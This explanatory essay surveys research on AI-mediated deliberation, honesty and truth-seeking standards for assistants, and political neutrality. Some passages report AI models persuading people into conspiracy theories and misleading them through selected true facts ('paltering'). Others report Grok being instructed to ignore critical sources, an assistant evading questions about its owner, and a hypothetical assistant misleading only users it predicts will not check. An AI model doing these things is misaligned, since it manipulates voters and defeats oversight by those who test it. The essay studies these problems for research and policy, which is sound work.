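In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a statement designed to satisfy thousands of people could be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could read the statement at every level and see where their own point had disappeared.

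In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe objects to making agreement the target at all. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. A discussion can succeed even if people still disagree afterwards, provided they understand the disagreement better.

Newer experiments give mixed support for AI in group discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied 879 people in live text discussions about how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive. Participation was no more equal than before, however, and the facilitators measurably steered the groups. Participants' approval is therefore weak evidence that a process is fair. These findings do not contradict the Habermas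 Machine results, because moderating a live conversation is a different task from drafting a joint statement.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that in some mixes of people and AI agents, groups converged strongly, but on more abstract expressions that contained less information. This is close to the blandness that Tessler and colleagues fear.

AI can also improve a discussion without drafting its conclusion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some of the 1,173 participants thought through an issue with a chatbot before meeting in small groups. The chatbot structured their reflection but did not push them towards a view. The quality of their discussions was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that had not reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than in groups whose members had reflected without AI.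 The benefit was largest where people disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for dissenters.

Helping a minority to speak is more delicate. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two methods in 24 groups. When the AI system raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. When it conveyed messages for minority members, those members took part more but felt less safe.

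Governments already use AI in public consultations, mostly for simpler tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a study, conducted with the OECD, of 50 uses in 22 countries. The most common were analysing comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. Translation can bring in people whom a consultation would otherwise exclude, but a careless summary can omit a point that only one person raised.

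All of these methods still require people to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this as the main limit on their scale and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would let far more people take part, but where the representatives lack information about a person, they might fall back on the same few arguments that models tend to produce.

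## Why ask that AI assistants be honest and seek the truth?

Someone who asks an assistant about politics usually can't tell whether a company, an official or a campaign has influenced the answer. One proposed remedy is to ask that assistants be honest and seek the truth, regardless of who runs them or what those people want.

### Three standards

People often treat truthfulness, honesty and truth-seeking as the same thing, but an assistant can meet one standard and fail another.

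- **Truthfulness** means not stating falsehoods, whatever the speaker believes.
- **Honesty** means stating only what one believes and not creating false impressions, including by selecting true facts.
- **Truth-seeking** means following the evidence to the best-supported answer, even an unwelcome one, and stating how uncertain it is.

| Case | Truthful? | Honest? | Truth-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
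| **Sincere error.** The assistant checks the county's website and repeats a voting deadline that the county has posted wrongly. | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Misleading selection.** It studies both sides of rent control, then lists only true facts that count against it. | Yes | No | In its research, but not in its answer |
| **Refusal to look.** It gives a familiar answer that happens to be right, and skips a new study that might contradict it. | Yes | Yes, unless it implies that it checked | No |

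Real cases can be harder to classify. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that chatbots described AI-generated political banners as real and a fake council poster as official. These look like sincere errors, because nobody had an obvious reason to want those answers. Schneier on Security's *The Need for Trustworthy AI* describes an older case in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, readily criticised other technology companies but said it didn't know whether Amazon was a monopoly. Alexa may have lacked the information, or the answer may have been a way of protecting Amazon.

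Honesty is difficult to define for a machine, since it is unclear whether a language model believes anything. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, would credit a system with whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour when it is working competently and correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. They also use "honest" in a narrower sense, which does not rule out misleading people with true facts. For any statement S, they define three properties:

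- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything also meets all three definitions, so developers have to aim for useful answers as well.

### The argument for honesty

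The case for a standard of honesty in politics runs as follows:

1. Many people will get political information through a few assistants.
2. They cannot check most of it.
3. Persuasion works largely through factual claims.
4. It is easier to establish that a statement is false than to establish why someone made it.
5. A standard of honesty therefore limits manipulation, whoever attempts it.

Many British voters already get political information from AI assistants. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked chatbots for information directly relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. The figures come from a survey of 2,499 adults, according to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. Pew's figure for the 2026 US midterms was lower, at 8% of adults, but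 the two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show a trend.

Voters can check a registration deadline in a minute, but a persuasive conversation may contain dozens of claims. They may also be unable to judge accuracy from their impressions of the text. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* summarises a meta-analysis of 24 publications on AI-made misinformation. The more recent studies reported that people found AI-generated text more accurate and credible, while scepticism about fake images had grown.

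People who cannot check an assistant don't necessarily end up misinformed. In the British trials, which involved 2,858 people, talking with AI increased belief in true political claims and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did. An assistant that nobody has corrupted may be no worse than an internet search. The argument for a standard depends more on what happens when somebody wants to use an assistant to mislead people.

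### Correcting false beliefs with facts

The best evidence that an assistant's facts can change minds comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to the Science Media Centre, fact-checks of a sample of the chatbot's arguments found 99% of them true.

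In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tried to find out which part of the conversation mattered. Participants described a theory they found convincing, and a model summarised it. The participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature at a time.

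| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model informs rather than persuades | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model still called the theory false but relied much more on stories and somewhat more on appeals to empathy. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.

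A second experiment used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from relevant evidence rather than from rapport or a long exchange.

Other studies support this explanation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect persists even when people think they are talking to a human. ADL's *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that the method also reduced belief in those theories, even though prejudice might have made people harder to convince. Several of these follow-ups come from the original team and are listed in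 Rand, Pennycook and Costello's *Human-AI dialogue research*, so more replications by other researchers would be valuable.

*AI Trials Observatory*, a November 2026 review by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, covers nine trials of AI dialogues. Velez and colleagues give its estimate of the average fall in conspiracy belief as 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.79 and 1.15 in the original study.

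Such figures depend partly on how researchers calculate them. *Just the Facts* included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so ratings varied less before the conversation than after it. The 10.9-point fall in the first experiment equals 0.70 of the standard deviation before the conversation, but 0.44 of the standard deviation afterwards.

Conspiracy theories also suit this method because the evidence against them is often strong. Support for a candidate or a tax seldom depends on one claim that evidence can refute. Telling models to use facts gave no overall advantage in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le on immigration and the minimum wage. The evidence that persuasion works largely through factual claims is therefore good for disputes about facts but weaker for disputes about political preferences.

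### Spreading false beliefs with the same method

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also talk them into one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a theory of their own choosing. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it.

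| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 points | 11.2 points |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the model spread conspiracy theories about as well as it corrected them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. In the experiment with safeguards removed, participants found the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. When it promoted the theory, they rated its arguments higher and their trust in AI rose more than when it argued against the theory. These results strongly support the premise that people cannot judge an assistant's honesty from the conversation alone.

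The instruction to be accurate cut the average rise in belief by more than half, to 4.8 points. This was partly because the model did not really try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to. In those conversations, it often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it presented accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Belief must therefore have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%, which is still about two-thirds of the rise without the instruction.

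In those conversations the model could mislead people with true statements. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, or put facts side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. With the instruction, the model's claims averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy when it promoted the theory and 91 when it argued against it.

There were also some signs that truth has an advantage. With its safeguards removed, the model moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 8% when it argued for one. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But few voters would get such a thorough correction within minutes.

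The experiment supports a standard of honesty, but not the claim that such a standard would limit manipulation "whoever attempts it". An operator who wants to deceive voters won't instruct the model to be accurate. The developer would have to train the model to resist deceptive instructions, or an outside body would have to enforce the standard. Neither would stop someone who runs an altered model on their own computer.

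### Judging statements instead of motives

If an assistant gives voters the wrong registration deadline, an official calendar is enough to show that the answer is false. But showing that the company lied would require evidence of what somebody knew and intended, or of what the model believed.

Evans and colleagues would test whether statements are true before testing whether a system believes them. A developer who wanted to avoid an honesty test could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. Responsibility might also be spread across many parts of a system, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know is false. And if training rewards a system both for being honest and for stating a particular falsehood, the system may learn to believe the falsehood.

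No assistant can avoid every error, so "Truthful AI" proposes a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Whether a statement meets this definition depends on what information the system had, what AI systems of the time can do, and how much accuracy the subject requires, but not on why the system made the statement.

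The wrong answer would be negligent if the official website listed the right deadline and the assistant could have checked it. It probably would not be negligent if a court had changed the deadline ten minutes earlier. On disputed questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a confident answer could be negligent when a more cautious one would not be. Evans and colleagues would focus first on severe falsehoods and make the standard stricter as AI improves.

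They give several reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than people:

- **Existing rules fit badly.** Laws and social norms against lying often depend on intent, and nobody can hold a model personally liable as they might an employee.
- **One system can mislead millions of people.** It could also lie only to those who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth, so that the people best able to expose it would never see the lie.
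- **A strict rule would cost less.** People have a stronger claim than machines to be free to say false things, and it is easier to monitor an AI system's statements than to monitor everyone's speech.

The last point is weaker for private political conversations, because monitoring them systematically would mean reading what voters ask. Test questions avoid this problem, but a system might respond to testers differently than to voters.

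### Who decides what is true?

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution. A certification body would test a system before its release, and an adjudication body would rule on complaints about statements the system made afterwards. If a statement was negligent, the adjudicators could hold the developer responsible for building an unreliable system, or the operator for instructing the system to mislead. An industry could set up these bodies itself, or a government could require them by law.

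Whoever controls such a body could also use it to suppress true statements. Evans and colleagues call this a serious danger and suggest that the body consider evidence from both sides, publish as much of its reasoning as it can, and keep reviewing its decisions so that an early mistake does not become permanent. They say it could also borrow features from courts, Wikipedia or prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. The rules would apply only to AI, not to human speech.

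An assistant could also challenge the accepted view if it made its uncertainty clear. In one of their examples, a system may say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. This gives unpopular ideas some protection but creates a loophole. If an assistant that normally answers confidently said it had "no idea" who won a certified election, many listeners would take that as a reason to doubt the result.

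Public pressure could distort the standard even without a takeover. If nearly everyone wanted to believe something false, a company whose assistant said otherwise might face an outcry, and the people who judge what is true might believe it too. Powerful groups would also have a strong incentive to compete for control of a body that decides what assistants may tell millions of voters. Good procedures make capturing the body harder, but they don't remove that incentive.

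The danger grows with the range of questions that a body can settle and with its power to punish. A government that wants to control debate would gain less from a body that rules only on voting deadlines, vote totals and the text of bills than from one that rules on the effects of immigration. This is a good reason to start with narrow standards, although they would not cover many misleading political answers. Several independent evaluators would also reduce the danger, because voters and journalists could see where they disagree.

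### Selective truth and misplaced trust

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is the clearest example of what a rule against falsehoods would miss. Persuasion does not have to involve falsehoods. Earlier experiments found that making chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed the paper's accuracy threshold. The test covered only one model, but the result may mean that newer models can supply more facts without losing accuracy. If so, a rule against falsehoods will catch fewer attempts to manipulate people.

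Evans and colleagues propose a partial answer called truthfulness amplification, in which users question the assistant about its own replies. A voter who has just read eight facts against rent control could ask, "Would a knowledgeable third party think you have misled me?" The assistant would have to admit the omission, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood that an evaluator could catch.

But a voter will ask such a question only if they are already suspicious. An assistant that knows a lot about its users might also predict who will ask, and mislead only those who won't. Certifiers could ask the questions for everyone before a model's release, but they cannot anticipate every conversation.

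A standard could even make deception more effective. If it removes obvious lies, people may trust assistants more, and anyone who wants to manipulate people can switch to selective truths. Suppose an assistant gives 10 misleading answers in every 1,000 and users believe half of what it says. On average, five misleading answers will deceive them. If a standard cuts the misleading answers to six but users then believe 90% of what the assistant says, the average rises to 5.4.

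In the same example, users would also believe about 895 of the 994 good answers, instead of 495 of 990. That would usually be a large gain, unless somebody had chosen to mislead users on the six questions that mattered most, such as questions about a close election. Whether a standard does good on balance therefore depends on which falsehoods remain as well as how many.

Experiments suggest that trust matters less than this objection assumes. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a further drop of about 2 points in conspiracy belief, but even people with relatively low trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points. In the experiments where GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, earlier trust in AI had no consistent effect. Since distrust gives people only limited protection, leaving assistants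 unreliable to keep users wary would be a poor defence. Telling users what the standard covers, and showing them examples of misleading answers that would pass it, would be better.

### Questions of value

Truthfulness cannot settle many political disputes, because they are not mainly about facts. Two people could agree on how much rent control would help existing tenants and how many new homes it would prevent, and still disagree about the policy because one cares more about those tenants and the other about people who need new homes.

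An honest assistant can still help by saying which parts of an answer are estimates and which depend on what the voter values. It should not present a preference for existing tenants as a finding of economics. A voter who knows what the evidence does not settle is better able to decide, and anyone who wants to influence the decision has to argue openly about values. The standard of honesty does not determine how much space each side's values deserve, or whether the assistant should give its own opinion.

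### "Truth-seeking" as a slogan

In April 2023 Elon Musk announced that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI has since promoted Grok in those terms. The US order against "woke AI" also calls for truth-seeking. Truth-seeking is an attractive goal because it requires more than truthfulness. An assistant could avoid falsehoods by repeating safe, familiar answers and never looking at new evidence. But the goal is also easy to abuse, because anyone who thinks the media or the universities are biased can call an assistant that agrees with them truth-seeking.

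Some of the Grok incidents clearly departed from the goal of seeking the truth. The instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation excluded unwelcome evidence. The later instruction to assume that the media were biased settled in advance a question that Grok should have examined case by case. These incidents show why a company's description of its aims is not enough, though they do not prove that every version of Grok fails to seek the truth.

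Truth-seeking concerns how an assistant reaches an answer, so nobody can test it with a single question. Three tests would give the word a more definite meaning:

- **Reverse the findings.** Testers write two versions of an invented study with identical methods. In one, rent control reduces building, and in the other it increases building. The assistant should find the same strengths and weaknesses in both methods, even if it has good reason to find one result more surprising.
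- **Score forecasts.** The assistant gives a probability *p* that something will happen, such as a fall in building permits next year. Once the result is known, testers calculate (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The average of these numbers is the Brier score, and lower is better. An assistant that always says 50% scores 0.25. One that says 80% and is right eight times in ten scores 0.16, so the test rewards knowledge as well as caution.
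- **Ask about the owner.** Testers put matching questions about the developer and its rivals, then compare the answers and, where possible, the sources that the assistant opened. This test could have caught both Alexa's silence about Amazon and Grok's instruction about Musk.

Forecasts cannot settle questions about the past, and a developer could train a model to do well on familiar tests. But none of these tests requires the tester to decide beforehand whether rent control works, so they are harder for a government or company to capture than a list of approved answers.

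## What would it mean for an assistant to be politically neutral?

People who want an assistant to be both honest and politically neutral can mean quite different things by "neutral". Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, but acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

### Six meanings of neutrality

The main candidates are:

- **Refusal.** The assistant declines to answer political questions.
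- **All sides.** It presents every significant view and endorses none.
- **Equal help.** It gives people on opposing sides help of the same quality.
- **Public opinion.** It gives each view space in proportion to how many people hold it.
- **Expert consensus.** It reports what most specialists think.
- **The user's values.** It adopts the outlook of whoever is asking.

The table applies each meaning to three questions. Climate scientists have settled the first, though many politicians on the American right dispute the answer.

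| Meaning | Is human activity warming the climate? | Should abortion be legal? | Whom should I vote for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds a well-supported answer | Takes no side and gives no help | Gives no bad advice, and no good advice |
| All sides | May make weak doubts look strong | Sets out the main arguments | Describes the candidates |
| Equal help | Gives everyone an equally good answer | Writes equally good essays for both sides | Compares candidates the same way for everyone |
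| Public opinion | Gives doubters as much space as they have in polls | Gives different answers in different countries | Favours whoever leads the polls |
| Expert consensus | Says yes | Can settle medical facts only | Has no experts to consult on what a voter should want |
| The user's values | May tell sceptics what they want to hear | Agrees with each user | Names the closest match |

Equal help, which Anthropic's Paired Prompts test measures, requires, for example, that an assistant write equally good essays for supporters and opponents of abortion rights. It doesn't settle what the assistant should say when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. An assistant could write excellent essays for both sides and still tell everyone who asked that one side was right.

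### False balance on a settled fact

If an assistant gives one paragraph to the evidence for human-caused warming and another to the doubts, a reader may wrongly conclude that scientists are evenly split. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem, known as false balance, among the drawbacks of presenting several viewpoints.

Wikipedia's rule, as *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises it, is that a neutral article presents significant views fairly and in proportion, and does not exaggerate fringe ones. An assistant that followed this rule would need to know what the views should be in proportion to. Suppose nearly all climate scientists accept a finding and 40% of voters reject it. The doubters would get a sentence if space were divided according to scientists' views, but almost half the answer if it were divided according to voters'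 views.

Following the evidence can also look partisan. Suppose two parties each make 20 factual claims, and the evidence contradicts 12 of one party's claims and 4 of the other's. An accurate assistant will contradict the first party three times as often. On a test that counts contradictions, it would appear to favor the second party, and it could even out the count only by getting at least eight claims wrong.

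A developer could abuse this argument by presenting its own opinions as the evidence. Expert consensus is a safer guide, but only on narrow factual questions such as what is causing global warming.

One way to combine the different meanings is to sort questions by type first. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI does this, using rules that it drew from interviews with senior experts. Under these rules, an assistant should correct a false premise in a question without overcorrecting. If the user asks what the government should do, the assistant should present the positions without steering the user toward one. If the user asks for an argument for one side, the assistant should write it, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality. The rules also count it as a fault to treat weak evidence as equal to strong evidence.

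Two experts separately applied these rules to about 160 replies. Their agreement scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were 0.72 on whether each reply was neutral and 0.65 on which way the biased replies leaned. The second score is just below the company's own minimum of 0.67. The rules are therefore usable, but informed people still disagree about some cases. Much also depends on how questions are sorted, and the two parties might dispute whether "Do voter ID laws suppress turnout?" is factual or loaded.

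### Abortion and equal approval

Experts can tell a user how often abortions cause complications, but they cannot settle what moral status a fetus has. For questions like this, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition based on what people on each side think of the answer:

1. Ask people on both sides how much they approve of several possible answers.
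2. Discard any answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less.
3. From those that remain, choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

They tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, using questions based on real Reddit posts. The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4. The balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

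| Answer | Liberal side | Conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The balanced answer has the smallest gap. A refusal that scored 0.50 with both sides would have no gap, but the second step would remove that refusal because both sides prefer the balanced answer. When the researchers also compared the default answers of four other models, the balanced answer came out best on 12 of the 20 issues.

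On abortion, one of the harder issues, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". People who consider one side indefensible will not accept a two-sided answer as neutral.

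People's approval of an answer is also a poor test of whether it is true. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. Participants in one of the conspiracy experiments found the chatbot about equally unbiased whichever side it argued, which gives some reason for doubt.

The balanced answers may also be less useful than people's approval suggests. Phan and colleagues warn that an assistant can look unbiased by saying nothing of substance. Their examples are a short, generic encyclopedia-style entry and a long list of facts that ends with the statement that the subject "remains a significant debate". They want an assistant to weigh the considerations and reach a meaningful assessment. An assistant that ends its answer by noting that reasonable people disagree could win approval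 from both sides without meeting that standard.

An assistant that avoided influencing anyone would be worse still. Stray and colleagues point out that it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

### A centre that moves

If neutrality means staying near the centre of public opinion, what counts as neutral depends on the place and the date. The study by Stray and colleagues includes a government guarantee of health coverage for everyone among its 20 divisive American issues, but few parties in western Europe campaign against such a guarantee. An assistant that reflected British opinion in 1910 would have treated votes for women as an open question. An assistant that learned where the centre lies from older text might also lag behind its users' opinions.

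A single left-right scale doesn't describe every dispute either. Stray and colleagues found that Americans' views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to whether they were liberal or conservative, so they define the sides separately for each issue.

Someone still has to decide how many sides to include. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population is *n*, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people should have its position included. With four positions and 1,000 people, a group of 250 would qualify. This stops an editor from excluding a large group, but it ignores the strength of each group's arguments, so a well-argued proposal with 5% support could be left out.

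### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no assistant can be fully neutral, for several reasons:

- **Neutrality rests on values.** People who defend it usually appeal to tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly.
- **The middle is also a position.** A moderate view of abortion is a view of abortion.
- **Silence has effects.** If one side is already stronger, declining to take part can help it.
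- **Nobody can verify neutrality completely.** The effects of an answer are uncertain, and outsiders cannot be sure of a developer's intentions.
- **Models are imperfect.** They learn from biased text and biased human ratings, and because their output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about liberal neutrality, the idea that a government should not favour one conception of a good life over others. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains, Rawls held that no state could achieve all three together, and that neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions inevitably influence how people live.

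An assistant can likewise be neutral in aim and procedure but not in effect. Its developer might have no wish to help either party, and the assistant might follow the same procedure for both. But if it explained clearly that a popular tax cut would mostly benefit a few thousand people, support for the tax cut might fall.

A further objection is that choosing which questions count as contested is itself political. Some opponents of abortion believe that a fetus's right to life is no more open to debate than anyone else's, and some supporters of legal abortion believe the same about a woman's right to control her body. An assistant that presents abortion as something reasonable people disagree about contradicts both groups.

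Fisher and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests of models from 2024 and early 2025. They wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6% of the time. Someone who regards these rights as settled would see false balance in Claude's answers, but a government that rejects some of them would see bias in GPT-4o's. Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective.

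### Approximations and replies

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers can still approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to an assistant's behaviour as a whole, and one to all the assistants that people can use.

| Level | Approximation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refuse | The user gets no information |
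| Answer | Give related facts without answering directly | The user may be frustrated, and the choice of facts can hint at a view |
| Answer | Present all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| Answer | Take a side and label the bias | The answer can still influence people |
| Assistant | Treat all users and comparable topics alike | Less personal help, and everyone may get the same slant |
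| Assistant | Reflect each user's own bias | Users may hear fewer opposing views |
| Assistant | Publish the assistant's known biases | The biases remain |
| All assistants | Offer many assistants with different biases | Confusion, and more chances for unsafe systems to spread |

These methods can conflict. For example, an assistant cannot both treat all users alike and reflect each user's bias. If it refuses requests from only one side, each refusal may look neutral, but its overall behaviour is slanted.

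One reply to the impossibility argument is that developers can achieve neutrality of justification, which means that the reasons for a rule do not assume that one way of life is better than others. Fisher and colleagues accept that this reply may be right. For example, a developer could justify giving both sides equal help by saying that voters should make up their own minds. That reason still relies on a value, but one that people with very different politics can share.

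Stray and colleagues offer a more practical reply. They argue that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must, and that researchers can measure trust without finding a perfect midpoint. Critics of formal equality would object that treating a strong side and a weak one equally preserves the strong side's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that their method gives a small group's approval the same weight as a large group's, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. This answers the objection when the weaker side is a minority, but it is less convincing when a small group is rich or well connected.

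The impossibility argument succeeds against any company that calls its assistant "neutral" without explaining in what sense. But it does not show that all assistants are equally biased, or excuse a developer that adds a slant on purpose. People can tell a careful referee from one who has taken a bribe, even though no referee is perfectly impartial.

### Openly partisan assistants

If every assistant has some slant, one option is to let companies advertise it and let users choose, as newspapers with a declared editorial line do. Declaring the slant removes the concealment that can turn persuasion into manipulation. Some users, such as campaign volunteers, may also want a partisan assistant. Musk and xAI have promoted Grok's politics, and Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their values, within its usage policy.

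Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" to help people choose an assistant. It might show the assistant's lean on economic and social questions separately, along with likely sources of bias such as its training data. But a label gives limited protection. In research they cite, also led by Fisher, biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias.

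The larger risk is that people who use different assistants will stop agreeing on the facts. Two neighbours can argue productively about a school bond if one cares more about class sizes and the other about taxes, but that is much harder if their assistants give different figures for what the bond adds to a typical tax bill, such as $50 a year and $500 a year.

A partisan assistant could adopt its users' values without changing the facts. A conservative assistant might discuss border security first and a liberal one might start with the treatment of migrants, but both would give the same figures for crossings. This would preserve most of the benefits of letting people choose their assistant. But the requirement to keep to the facts would be hard to enforce, because an assistant can mislead people by mentioning some true facts and leaving out others, and its users may prefer the selection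 that flatters them.

Stray and colleagues think that several widely trusted, balanced assistants would be better for society than rival assistants each trusted by only one side, though they also see a place for advocacy. Their results suggest that balance need not drive people away, since approval of balanced answers was on average less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's side. But participants rated single answers in a paid survey, which is different from choosing an assistant to use every day. Even a small preference for agreement could matter if users can switch easily.

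Ghosh and colleagues propose a compromise in which one assistant shows several personas with different viewpoints side by side. Users could see the disagreement without opening a second app. The personas would usually come from the same underlying model, though, so they might share its gaps and offer the same few familiar arguments. Researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated measures or expert ratings, so it is unclear how voters would use one.

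### Should an assistant recommend a candidate?

When someone asks only "Who should I vote for?", an assistant can name a candidate only by using its own values or guessing the user's. The case for answering is stronger if the user provides the values. Citizen Digital's *Chatbots at the ballot box* describes a Brazilian user who asked Grok which presidential hopeful best met six criteria listed in the user's post. That is closer to a matching task, which the assistant can do well or badly.

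Voters in many countries already use online questionnaires for this purpose, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. A typical one asks for a voter's positions and priorities and calculates the distance to each party:

D = Σ *w* × |*x* − *z*|

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's, and *w* is how important the issue is to the voter. The best match is the party with the smallest total.

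Suppose a voter places herself at 9 on immigration, 4 on climate and 6 on taxes, with importance ratings of 5, 2 and 3. Party A stands at 10, 8 and 7, so its distance from her, weighted by importance, is 5 + 8 + 3 = 16. Party B stands at 6, 4 and 6, so its distance is 15 + 0 + 0 = 15, and the questionnaire recommends B. If the designers had left out the climate question, it would have recommended A, whose distance would have been 8 to B's 15.

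Voting questionnaires are not neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss voting guide Smartvote, which found that seemingly small choices about questions, weights and how to measure the distance between voters and candidates substantially changed the recommendations.

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested whether an assistant could do the same job. For each of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the voter's positions and priorities on taxes, immigration and climate and had it choose a party. They compared its choices with the actual votes and with the results of the formula above, using experts' estimates of where the parties stood.

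Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of people. For just over half, its choice was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. The predicted benefit was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This matters because the people who use voting guides tend to be young, well educated and already interested in politics.

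The comparison with actual votes makes Gemini look better than it should, since people also vote on pensions, foreign policy, or whether they trust a party's leader. The comparison with the formula is fairer and shows a clear skew. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of people, compared with 19% for the formula. Most of the extra recommendations went to people the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-market FDP. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why. Gemini may have placed the parties differently from the experts, or learned more about the AfD because the media write about it so much.

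In the Dutch test that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) describes, the skew favoured two parties from opposite sides. Euronews (2025) reports an argument that chatbots should decline to give voting advice, just as they decline to help people make improvised weapons. The comparison is too strong, because a mismatched vote is a much smaller harm and voters have a legitimate need for advice. But one skewed assistant, unlike a badly informed friend, can mislead a great many people in the same direction.

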